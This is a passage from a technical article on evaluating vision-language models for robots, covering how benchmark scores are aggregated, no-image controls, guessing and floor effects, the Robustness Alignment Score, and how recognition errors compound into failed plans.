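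The coordinate format is a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues asked every model for coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. *FindIt* (2026), a box-drawing benchmark, assumes that GPT models return pixel coordinates and that Qwen3-VL uses a normalised scale. A model that converts imperfectly between the two could produce slightly misplaced boxes that pass at an IoU of 0.50 but fail at 0.95. *GroundingME* (2026) left out GPT-5's results because its boxes were displaced under the shared prompt. But format is probably not the whole explanation. *FindIt* tested GPT-5.4 in the format that suited it best, and the model still scored 42.5 on object detection at an IoU of 0.50, compared with 66.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

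### How a changed mix can reverse a comparison

All the models on the RoboStressBench leaderboard answered the same questions, so the same weights apply to each of them. Comparisons between two sets of questions don't have this protection. Suppose one model answers 100 questions about bright pictures and 100 about dim ones, with these invented results:

| Ability | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
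| Planning | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| **All questions** | **58 of 100 (58%)** | **72 of 100 (72%)** |

Dim light lowers the score for each ability by 10 points, but the overall score rises by 14 because the dim set contains more of the easier planning questions. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The change in the overall score has two parts:

change in A = Σ (average weight × change in score) + Σ (average score × change in weight)

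Each average covers the bright and dim sets. Both abilities have an average weight of 0.5 and lose 10 points, so the first part is −10. Planning's weight rises by 0.6 and its average score is 85, which adds 51 points. Localisation's weight falls by 0.6 and its average score is 45, which subtracts 27 points. The second part is therefore +24, and the total change is −10 + 24 = 14 points.

If both sets had the same weights, the second part would be zero, and the overall score could not rise while every ability got worse. With equal weights in this example, the score falls from 70% to 60%.

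Simpson's paradox also occurs in real data. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) reprints medical results in which one treatment did better than another in each of two studies, at 81 of 87 patients (93%) against 234 of 270 (87%), and 192 of 263 (73%) against 55 of 80 (69%). When the studies were combined, the same treatment did worse, at 273 of 350 (78%) against 289 of 350 (83%). For robots, the risk of such a reversal is greatest when someone compares overall scores from different reports. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that developers choose their own sets of benchmarks, which barely overlap.

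### The case for a single score

A single score has advantages. An average over 7,183 questions varies less by chance than a state score based on 633. A developer who can install only one model also has to combine the scores. Choosing a better planner over a better pointer implies a weight for each ability, even if nobody writes the weights down, and a published average at least makes them visible.

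An overall score also loses little information if the same models are best at everything. Researchers test this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 language models on six benchmarks and estimated that the six scores contain about 1.7 independent signals. Two of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.96, so reporting both adds very little. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores.

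The evidence is weaker for robotics. On Navasardyan and Davtyan's 12 benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 55.2% of the variation, and the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.49. That factor closely followed the models' general ability on nine benchmarks unrelated to robotics. With the effect of general ability removed, the average correlation fell to 0.25, but the two pointing benchmarks still correlated at 0.80. Pointing therefore seems to be partly a separate ability, which a general score would not show.

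RoboStressBench's published scores allow the same test. Across all 16 models, each of the ten pairs of its five tasks has a positive rank correlation, from about 0.5 to 0.91, with an average of 0.74. The correlation is highest between target grounding and planning, even though one requires a location and the other a choice of steps. This supports using a single score. Equal weights also leave the order of the other 11 models almost unchanged, with only the seventh and eighth swapping places.

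Among the five best models, however, the correlation between target grounding and planning is −0.7. Qwen3.6-27B is the best of the five at target grounding and the worst at planning. With only five models, about 12% of random orderings would give a correlation at least this negative. Selecting models with similar overall scores also makes a negative correlation more likely, because a model that is weaker at one task must be stronger at another to reach the same total. But buyers usually choose between models with similar overall scores, and the overall score omits most of the differences that matter for that choice.

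Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, where they compared how VLMs ranked on the different abilities in MMBench. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6, while correlations among the 50 strongest were clearly lower. They suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models already have the basics and differ more on harder tasks.

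Correlations can also obscure how individual models perform. GPT-5.5 has the highest spatial reasoning score of the 16 models, at 80.3%, but the lowest state understanding score, at 38.9%. The correlation between the two tasks is about 0.5 with GPT-5.5 included and 0.82 without it. The other models follow a common pattern fairly closely, but predicting GPT-5.5's state understanding score from that pattern would give a result that is much too high.

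### Weights from expected use

The most useful weights for a particular robot depend on the work it will do. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a framework for ranking systems across several tasks, lets users include their own preferences in the ranking. A robot that already has a good object detector might use a VLM only to check the state of objects and choose steps. If the RoboStressBench scores for those two tasks count equally, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B ranks first with 84.2%, more than six points ahead of the next model. Another robot might have its own planner and need the VLM only for the benchmark's two grounding tasks. If those count equally, the same model ranks eighth with 40.3%.

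These weights require a forecast of what the robot will do, which a developer may not have before deployment. They also leave out how serious each error is. A robot may check whether a pan is hot only once a day, but a mistake there is worse than twenty failed attempts to find a spoon. Multiplying each task's frequency by the severity of an error would account for this, but someone has to estimate the severity. If the aim is only to stop near-duplicate tasks from counting twice, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes setting weights by how similar the tasks are, which requires a good measure of similarity.

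### The worst cell

All these averages let a strong result make up for a weak one. A robot that plans perfectly but can't find the glass still fails, so a developer might instead judge a model by its lowest score:

A_worst = the smallest A_c

Ranking models by their worst category score instead of their overall score can change their order. In RoboStressBench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ranks first overall and Gemini-3.1 ranks tenth. If the benchmark's 16 visual conditions are the categories, both models score lowest on stacked objects. Gemini gets 27.3% there and Qwen gets 27.1%, so Gemini ranks narrowly ahead of Qwen by worst score.

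The lowest score can reflect a strict scoring rule rather than a weak ability. For 15 of the 16 models, the lowest of the five task scores is target grounding, which includes the boxes scored at an IoU threshold of 0.95. Lucky guesses can also raise scores on the other tasks that have multiple-choice questions. A developer can avoid comparing scores on such different scales by setting a minimum for each ability, such as 90% on planning and 80% on boxes at an IoU of 0.50, and rejecting any model that falls below any of them.

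Worst-cell scores are also noisy, and they tend to fall as the number of cells grows, even when the model's true accuracy is unchanged. If a model's true accuracy were 70% in each of 20 cells and each cell had 50 questions, its lowest score would typically be about 58% by chance alone.

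## Why a steady score can hide a loss of visual ability

Splitting results by ability and stressor helps only if a cell's score drops when the model sees less, and often the score stays steady. The model may already have been answering from the question text. It may also get some questions right by luck that it previously got wrong, which offsets its new mistakes, or its score may already be about as low as it can go. In each case the score barely changes under stress, which is easy to mistake for robustness.

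### Answers that don't depend on the picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 VLMs questions about street scenes seen from a car. The four tasks in their benchmark, DriveBench, are perception (the surroundings and how objects are moving), prediction (what those objects will do next), planning (which actions are safe) and behaviour (the car's own steering and speed).

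The models answered questions using clean pictures, pictures with 15 kinds of damage (including darkness, rain, motion blur and failed cameras), and completely black pictures. The black pictures are a no-image control, meaning the model gets the question but no usable picture. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of 100, which another language model assigned.

| Task | Clean | Damaged (average) | No image |
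|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 |
| Prediction | 51.30 | 49.94 | 49.05 |
| Planning | 75.75 | 75.36 | 73.21 |
| Behaviour | 45.40 | 44.33 | 50.03 |

Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's planning score by only 2.5 points, so the 0.4-point drop with damaged pictures is weak evidence of robustness. On perception and behaviour, GPT-4o did better with black pictures than with clean ones.

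The damage lowered people's scores from 47.67 to 38.32 on perception and from 69.51 to 54.09 on behaviour, so it did remove useful information. The human participants didn't answer the planning questions, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's steady planning score.

In planning, a clean picture added 2.54 points to GPT-4o's score and a damaged one added 2.15. With the damaged picture, GPT-4o kept 99.5% of its score but only about 85% of the picture's contribution. The 85% is very uncertain because a contribution of 2.5 points is so small. The small contribution also means that GPT-4o hardly used vision in planning, so damaging the picture could have little effect on the score.

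LLaVA-NeXT's planning score was similarly steady, at 45.27 with clean pictures and 44.36 with damaged ones, but it fell to 27.58 without a picture. So the model was using the pictures and, at least on average, coping with the damage. The clean and damaged scores alone would not show how it differed from GPT-4o.

DriveBench dates from January 2025 and its models are old, so these scores are weak evidence about current VLMs. But any benchmark with guessable answers can have the problem they illustrate, however new the model is.

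### Where a blind model gets its points

Models earn some of their points because one answer is correct much more often than the others. DriveBench takes its questions from an earlier dataset, DriveLM, in which "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. A program that always gives this answer scores about 78.6% on these questions in sunshine, in fog or with the camera covered.

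Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions, of which 786 have "going straight" as the answer and 214 involve a turn. It gets every straight case right in any weather, but recognises half the turns in clear weather and none in fog. Its accuracy falls from 89.3% in clear weather to 78.6% in fog, which still sounds respectable even though it misses every turn. Averaging its accuracy on straight cases with its accuracy on turns gives a fall from 75% to 50%, the same score as a model that always gives the same answer.

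Xie and colleagues chose their 200 scenes to balance the answers better, but some imbalance may remain. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage. Its larger version scored 50.0% on the multiple-choice perception questions with both clean and black pictures. These questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. If the model answered "going ahead" every time, that answer must be correct for about half of the questions.

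Models can also infer an answer from the wording of the question. Many DriveBench questions state which camera shows an object and where it is in the frame, and Xie and colleagues suggest that models use this information to guess how the object is moving. Without a picture, GPT-4o scored 59.5% on the perception questions, well above both random guessing and LLaVA-1.5's 50%.

Xie and colleagues may have made this worse by favouring cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, on the grounds that those pictures must contain enough visual evidence. But if GPT-4o does as well without the picture, its correct answers are little evidence that the picture was sufficient, and the selection may have favoured questions that are easy to guess.

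Models also gained points from the automatic grading, because GPT-3.5-turbo used a rubric that gives some credit for style. In one example with water on the lens, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL each scored 60 out of 100 for a list of important objects. Of those 60 points, 25 were for clarity and grammar and none were for describing motion. Xie and colleagues note that most of the models' answers to this question mention traffic signals and pedestrians that aren't visible in the damaged pictures. Busy streets usually have both, so the answers sound reasonable.

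The grader gave lower scores when it had more information. In another example, the score was 86 when the grader had only the rubric, the correct answer and the model's answer. It fell to 65 when the grader also had the question, and to 60 when a description of the object was added. But lenient grading can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's plain multiple-choice accuracy on perception also held steady without a picture.

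Models can also keep their scores up by guessing when they can't see. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark pictures fell by 13.0 points. Across the models, answers became more uncertain, and some stated that the picture was too damaged to tell. A benchmark that marks "I can't tell" as wrong rewards guessing, but for a robot that answer is often better than a confident guess, because the robot can turn on a light or move closer.

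A no-image control must also remove every other source of the information in the images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system maintained 96% accuracy under severe visual damage. But the second version of the system also receives a written list of nearby objects from the dataset's annotations. The list gives each object's type, distance and movement, such as a stopped car about 28 metres away. A model with this list could answer many questions without any images, so the 96% may not reflect what it can see.

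### No-image controls on newer models

Newer models can depend heavily on visual input when the questions require it. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, built Causal-Plan-Bench, a benchmark of 1,200 questions from videos that mostly show people working with their hands. For the control, they removed the videos, still frames and any text derived from them, and kept the questions and scoring the same.

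| Questions about | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, no vision | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full input | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is possible | 39.67 | 24.33 | 40.67 | 23.33 |
| What an action changes | 36.00 | 23.00 | 36.00 | 20.67 |
| How steps fit together | 33.73 | 14.07 | 37.13 | 19.60 |
| Repairing plans and recovering from failure | 38.57 | 18.87 | 38.90 | 14.07 |
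| **Overall** | **36.99** | **20.07** | **38.18** | **19.42** |

Models can earn points by guessing, so although GPT-5.6 Sol's no-vision score is a little over half its full score, this doesn't mean half its ability came from the text. The first two rows cover four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores 25%, and both models scored slightly below that without vision. The other two cover open-ended questions, where a plausible answer can earn partial credit even if the model has seen nothing.

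How Lu and colleagues chose the questions probably explains much of the contrast with DriveBench. Two experts reviewed each candidate question and could reject it if a model could solve it without the intended evidence. The grading was also more careful. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the open-ended answers, and Lu and colleagues compared its scores with those of three experts on 900 answers. Its scores averaged about 3 points higher than the experts', too little to explain the nearly 20-point gap between full input and no vision on these questions. GPT-5.6 Sol also generated the questions, which is a reason for some caution about its own results, but Gemini shows the same pattern.

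Causal-Plan-Bench shows that these models need the video, but it has no stressors such as darkness or blur, so it doesn't show how the models perform when the video is degraded. Measuring that requires asking the same questions with clean, degraded and missing images, as Saxena and colleagues did.

RoboStressBench reports no such control, so we can't tell why Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 99.8% on the benchmark's planning questions. The model may have interpreted nearly every difficult picture correctly, but it may also have picked the most sensible option without using the picture, or learned similar questions in training.

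The 30B model's other scores make exceptional visual ability an unlikely explanation for its planning score. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 64.2% on planning, yet it did better than the 30B model on spatial reasoning (73.4% to 71.9%) and on marking where an object could go (45.3% to 39.4%). Running the 821 planning questions with all-black images would help settle this. A score near 95% would mean the planning questions hardly test vision for the 30B model, while a score near chance would mean it uses the images.

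No-image scores can also be misleading. On DriveBench's perception questions, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 60.0% with clean images and 23.5% with black ones, below the 33% expected from random guessing. It probably declined to answer some questions or kept choosing an option that was rarely right. Subtracting 23.5 from 60.0 would therefore overstate how much the images helped, and the guessing rate is a fairer baseline.

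### When new mistakes and new successes cancel

A model that does use the picture can still have a steady score, because accuracy counts only the net change. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with clean pictures and again with blurred ones. Blur turns 80 right answers wrong and 90 wrong answers right. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, although 170 answers have changed between right and wrong:

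change in accuracy = (90 − 80) ÷ 1,000 = +1 point

share of answers that changed = (90 + 80) ÷ 1,000 = 17%

Blur can make the robot more dangerous even if the first figure alone makes it look harmless or slightly helpful. This would happen if the 80 new mistakes were about whether a pan is hot and the 90 new successes were about the colour of a mug. A benchmark can avoid this misreading by publishing the counts of both new mistakes and new successes, which are also used in a significance test for paired answers. Models that choose their words partly at random will change some answers even when the picture stays the same, so a second run on the clean pictures helps show how many changes to expect without blur.

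A model's wrong answer can become right even if the model sees no better. In an example from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o was given motion-blurred pictures and answered that the car was driving fast, which matched the correct answer and scored 100 out of 100. They attribute the answer to the blur itself. The same reasoning would fail for a slow car filmed with a shaking camera.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured this turnover on a large scale with a benchmark called Bench-C. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and used three small VLMs to find questions whose answers changed as picture damage increased. From these they selected 849 with varied subjects. They applied 19 kinds of damage at five severities to each picture, giving 80,655 damaged versions, and tested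 13 VLMs on them.

| Clean picture | Damaged picture | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, but 16.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The share of changed answers is even higher if it includes switches from one wrong option to another. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, but chose a different option in 26% of cases. These percentages would be lower on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues deliberately picked questions with unstable answers.

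Many of the new successes may be luck. Suppose damage to the pictures had reduced the models to random guessing among four options on 31% of the questions. About 23% of the originally right answers would then become wrong, and about 8% of the originally wrong answers would become right. The actual figures were 23% and 10%. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that lucky guesses could account for most of the new successes. Sui and colleagues also interpret them as instability rather than real improvement.

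### Changes behind an unchanged answer

An answer can also stay the same while the probability the model assigns to it falls. On a multiple-choice question, a VLM assigns a probability to each option and answers with the most probable one. If blur lowers the probability of the right option from 70% to 40%, the answer may still be right, but slightly more blur could change it.

Sui and colleagues designed the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to measure such shifts. It uses two quantities to compare the probabilities for the clean and damaged versions of the same question.

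The first, C, is the mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness. If the answer is right, C is 1 minus the probability the model gave the chosen option. If the answer is wrong, C is that probability, so a confident wrong answer has a high C.

The second, S, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Sui and colleagues calculate it as the entropy of the probabilities divided by the maximum entropy for that number of options.

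Writing ΔC and ΔS for the changes from the clean picture to the damaged one, the score is

RAS = −ΔC − penalty

The penalty is the size of ΔC multiplied by the size of ΔS, and it applies only when one rises and the other falls. This happens when a model becomes more wrong and more certain, or when its answer improves while its probabilities become more evenly spread. RAS ranges from −2 to 1, and negative values mean reliability got worse.

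Here are three invented questions, each with A as the right answer. The probabilities are for options A, B, C and D.

| What happens | Clean (%) | Damaged (%) | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right but becomes less sure | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | −0.30 |
| Turns from right to confidently wrong | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 85, 5, 5 | −0.69 |
| Turns from wrong to barely right | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | +0.08 |

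For the second question, C rises from 0.30 to 0.85, so ΔC is 0.55. S falls by about 0.25, from 0.68 to 0.42. The penalty is 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 0.14, so RAS is −0.55 − 0.14 = −0.69.

The model gets two of the three questions right both before and after the damage, so its accuracy stays at 67%. Its average RAS is −0.30.

RAS can indicate an improvement when a low-confidence answer turns from right to wrong. Suppose the first option is correct and the probabilities change from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent. C falls from 0.60 to 0.40 because, under the formula, 40 percent confidence matches a wrong answer better than a right one. The spread is unchanged, so RAS is +0.20. Such cases weren't typical in Bench-C, where answers that turned wrong had an average RAS of −0.71.

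All 13 models had a negative average RAS, from −0.049 for mPLUG-Owl3 to −0.118 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL also had the highest accuracy on damaged pictures, at 55.2%. A buyer looking only at that accuracy would pick the model whose answers deteriorated most, although it might still be the best choice because it was so far ahead before the pictures were damaged.

RAS adds less than this contrast suggests, because subtracting damaged accuracy from clean accuracy gives almost the same ranking. Calculated from the ranks that Sui and colleagues published, the rank correlation between RAS and loss of accuracy is 0.96. Answers that stayed right had an average RAS of only −0.02, so the hidden weakening of correct answers was small on average, and most of the decline came from answers that changed. RAS is probably more useful for inspecting individual questions or conditions than for ranking models.

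Sui and colleagues also state in their abstract that mild damage can raise accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. This is possible for the reasons above, but the paper gives no figures for such a rise. Averaged over all kinds and severities of damage, every model lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy. The results by severity do show the two opposing effects, because as the damage got stronger, originally right answers deteriorated further while originally wrong ones improved on average, though by less.

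### Scores with no room to fall

If a model can barely do a task without a stressor, adding one can't lower its score much. Wu and colleagues show this with results for five model families before and after they edited a stressor into each picture. The last column gives retention, the stressed score divided by the clean one.

| Family | Clean | Stressed | Loss (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
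| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 | 0.70 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Under stress, Qwen3.6 gets about four times as many questions right as InternVL3.5, even though InternVL3.5 is the most robust family by both loss and retention and Qwen3.6 is the least. This is a floor effect, because InternVL3.5's score is so low to begin with that it can hardly fall.

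The strict rule for boxes is a likely cause. On the full benchmark, at most 0.5% of InternVL3.5's boxes and 0.1% of Molmo2's reached the required intersection over union of 0.95. A model that fails nearly every box question with a clean picture can't fail many more under stress.

Wu and colleagues don't give the mix of tasks in this subset, but InternVL3.5's score suggests that most are grounding questions. On the full benchmark, its three versions scored between 40% and 68% on each type of multiple-choice question. If a quarter of the subset were multiple choice and the model scored 40% on those questions, they alone would bring its subset score to 10%. The losses in the table are therefore probably weak evidence about planning or state understanding.

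The same rule could exaggerate Qwen3.6's loss. If editing shifted an object's outline slightly, a good box could fall below 0.95 even if the model found the object equally well. The annotators who checked the edited pictures could easily have missed a shift of a few pixels. Repeating the comparison at a threshold of 0.50 would reduce this problem. It would also raise InternVL3.5's starting score slightly, which would make a drop easier to see.

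A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions still scores above zero. DriveBench's behaviour questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean pictures and 24.0% without any. It showed no measurable ability on these questions even with clean pictures, so its steady score is not evidence that it could do the task without them.

At the other end of the scale, a ceiling effect occurs when the questions are so easy that a model can lose much of its ability and still answer them. Someone who takes off their glasses can still read a billboard, so a billboard is a poor eye test. If a VLM identifies large, well-separated objects 99% of the time in bright light and 98% in dim light, it may still be unable to see the detail it needs to find a thin glass among other glasses in dim light. A ceiling matters less if the robot's work is as easy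 as the test, for example if it only has to find large boxes.

### Choosing how to measure a loss

Loss in points is the simplest measure, and it is practical because it shows how many more mistakes the model will make per hundred questions. But a model with a low clean score can't lose many points. Retention adjusts for different starting scores, but it counts lucky guesses as ability, which favours weak models on multiple-choice tests.

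To correct for guessing, suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (A − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With four options, the chance accuracy g is 0.25. If accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, the loss is 30 points and retention is 0.57. Corrected for guessing, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and retention is 0.33, so the model has lost two thirds of its accuracy above chance.

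The correction can change which of two models looks more robust, as these results from Bench-C show. The last column assumes that guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Clean | Damaged | Loss (points) | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 31.1% | 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 11.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Emu3-Chat looks more robust by loss and by retention, but Qwen2.5-VL keeps a larger share of its score above guessing. The two models changed their chosen option about equally often, in 20% and 25% of cases. Emu3-Chat started with many more wrong answers, so it had more chances to correct one by luck. But Qwen2.5-VL's advantage depends on the guessing rate. If guessing scored 20%, corrected retention would be 0.73 for Emu3-Chat and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, practically a tie.

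The number of options is often a poor guide to g, because using it assumes that a model without the answer chooses at random. On DriveBench's perception questions, setting g to one third gives GPT-4o a corrected score of 0.39 with clean pictures, as if it could see the answer to 39% of them. Setting g to its no-image accuracy of 59.5% gives a score of about −0.01, which is no sign that the pictures helped. For grounding questions, the correction makes little difference because a random box almost never matches, so g is usually close to zero.

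If a model barely beats guessing with clean images, no formula can make the test a reliable measure of lost visual ability. On 200 four-option questions, a score of 27% with clean images is only four more correct answers than guessing would give on average. Losing two of those answers would halve the score corrected for guessing, and that could easily happen by chance.

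## How recognition errors spread into plans

On a benchmark of separate questions, a wrong answer loses one point and doesn't affect the other questions. But when a robot acts on the VLM's answers, one mistake can make every later step fail. If the VLM classifies a closed drawer as open, the arm may push a glass into the drawer front, and the rest of the plan no longer fits the scene. A VLM can therefore answer more than 90% of questions correctly and still fail most tasks.

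### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a plan works only if the model makes n judgements correctly. If each judgement is right with probability p, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, then

task success = p^n

With ten judgements at 90% accuracy, this gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Longer plans need much higher accuracy.

| Accuracy per judgement | 10 judgements | 50 judgements | 120 judgements |
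|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 89% |

The same arithmetic magnifies the effect of a stressor. If dim light lowers accuracy per judgement from 99% to 97%, the score on a question benchmark drops by only two points, but the success rate on a task with 50 judgements falls from 61% to 22%.

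### When the formula misleads

Errors often cluster within tasks. Suppose a robot attempts ten tasks, each requiring ten judgements, and a single wrong judgement fails the task. If it gets every judgement right in nine well-lit rooms and every judgement wrong in one dark room, its accuracy and success rate are both 90%. If the ten errors were spread across the ten tasks, accuracy would still be 90% but every task would fail. So 90% accuracy over ten judgements is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90%, and independent errors would give 35%. Errors are likely to cluster when a stressor such as darkness causes them, because a dark room affects every judgement the robot makes in it.

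Some errors are harmless. A robot fetching a glass can get the colour of the curtains wrong.

A robot can recover from some recognition errors. If it notices and corrects half of its mistakes, 90% accuracy is effectively 95%, and the chance of success on a plan that depends on ten judgements rises from 35% to 60%. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) reports that allowing a two-armed robot system more attempts to correct a failed plan consistently raised its success rate. *OpenGround* (2025) describes a system that finds an object in a 3D scene by first locating other objects that the instruction mentions. In a check of 50 failures and 50 successes, the system had mislocated one of these intermediate objects in 32% of the failures and 18% of the successes. With so few cases the gap could be chance, but nine searches succeeded despite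 such a mistake.

### Two ways to plan with a VLM

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a VLM for planning. It tests them on a simulated table, where the agent rearranges coloured blocks into columns, and in a simulated household, where a robot does jobs such as sorting books. Each setting has 75 tasks, divided equally into simple, medium and hard.

In one setting, the VLM answers yes-no questions for a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions using a list of facts and rules. These facts are called predicates, for example that the red block is at the top of its column. The VLM first answers a question about every visible predicate, and the planner uses the answers to make a plan. Before each action, the VLM checks the preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for the action to be possible. After the action,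 it checks whether the expected changes happened. If an answer differs from the expected one, the VLM checks all the predicates again and the planner makes a new plan.

In the other setting, the VLM plans directly. It gets the picture, the goal and the available actions, chooses what to do, and chooses again after seeing the result.

The table shows average success for five open models.

| Setting | Blocks | Household | Both |
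|---|---|---|---|
| VLM answers questions for a planner | 46% | 5% | 25% |
| VLM plans directly | 9% | 34% | 22% |

The combined scores are almost equal, although each setting is far better than the other in one of the two environments.

Merler and colleagues attribute the 5% partly to household predicates that are hard to judge. Even the strongest models scored below 90% when judging whether an object was open, within reach or next to another. Direct planning depended much less on the image than the question-answering setting did. When InternVL3.5-38B planned household tasks directly from blank images, its success rate stayed at 24%, because it could rely on common sense and on text about objects out of view. In the question-answering setting, the same model solved no tasks in either environment when given blank images.

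Symbolic planners may still be suited to homes despite the 5% result. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines Qwen3.5 models with a symbolic planner and reports success rates between 90.3% and 99.5% in two other household simulators. The system's plans are guaranteed to work in the simulator only if the planner's rules are sound and the VLM has identified the right objects. Its remaining errors are concentrated in object identification.

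### Equal accuracy, unequal success

Many of the models that Merler and colleagues tested answered at least 90% of the predicate questions correctly but often didn't achieve high task success. They attribute the gap to compounding errors, since a single task can require up to 120 correct answers. On the hard block tasks, the kind of error mattered too. All four models below had the same overall accuracy.

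| Model | All questions | "Is this block topmost?" | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 98% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 95% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98% | 81% | 8% |

At 98% accuracy and 120 questions, the formula predicts 9% success. This is close to the result for InternVL3.5-8B but far too low for the 38B model. Rounding can't explain the difference, because true accuracies of 97.5% and 98.5% would give 5% and 16%.

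The two InternVL models make their mistakes on different questions. With six blocks and four columns, a full description of the scene takes 84 questions: 6 on which blocks are topmost, 24 on which column each block is in, 30 on which block sits on which, and 24 on which column is left or right of another. Weighting the published accuracies by these counts gives 97.9% for both models. Most of the 8B model's errors are on the topmost questions, while most of the 38B model's errors are on which block sits on which.

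A block must be topmost before the agent can move it, so every move depends on one of those six questions. Both models were nearly perfect on the left-right questions, which raises their average, but the rule for moving blocks never uses those questions.

The formula fits the 8B model better if n counts only the topmost judgements. Hard tasks take 8 to 15 moves, so the predicted success rate ranges from about 19% (0.81^8) down to about 4% (0.81^15), and the actual rate is 8%. For the 38B model, the same calculation gives 100%, so its failures must have other causes.

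Each model had only 25 hard tasks and one attempt at each. The 38B model solved 15 and the 8B model solved 2, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4.1 solved 12 and GPT-5.2 solved 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the household, accuracy and success even moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the questions rose from 65% on simple tasks (4 to 6 actions) to 82% on hard ones (11 to 15 actions), but its success rate fell from 16% to zero.

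A wrong answer about a precondition is especially hard to recover from. If the VLM wrongly classifies the orange block as not topmost, the planner rules out a move it needs and may find no plan. If the VLM classifies an open window as closed, the robot tries to open it and the simulator rejects the action. The scene hasn't changed, so the VLM receives the same image and question and is likely to repeat its mistake. Including the failed attempt in the VLM's input made little difference.

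Missing an object can also corrupt several facts at once. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that detection errors in an earlier system, ViLaIn, carried over into its descriptions of how objects were related. To avoid treating every answer as certain, *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) proposes a planner that keeps the VLM's probability for each predicate. If the VLM assigns a 70% probability to a door being closed, the planner can look for steps likely to work whether the door is open or closed.

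### Replacing the VLM with a perfect object list

Per-question accuracy doesn't show how many task failures recognition errors cause. Oracle substitution measures this more directly by replacing one component's output with the correct answer and counting how many failures disappear.

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of test, with 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. The 120 Basic tasks give explicit instructions involving one or two objects, such as putting an apple on a table. The 90 Reasoning tasks only hint at the goal; for example, "I'm tired" means the robot should find a bed. The 90 Long-horizon tasks involve three to five objects. The robot has at most 60 steps for each task.

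The robot software has three replaceable parts, called probes. Perception lists the visible objects. Memory summarises progress and predicts which room to visit next. Planning chooses one action at a time. The parts pass text to each other, so researchers can change one part's output without altering the other parts.

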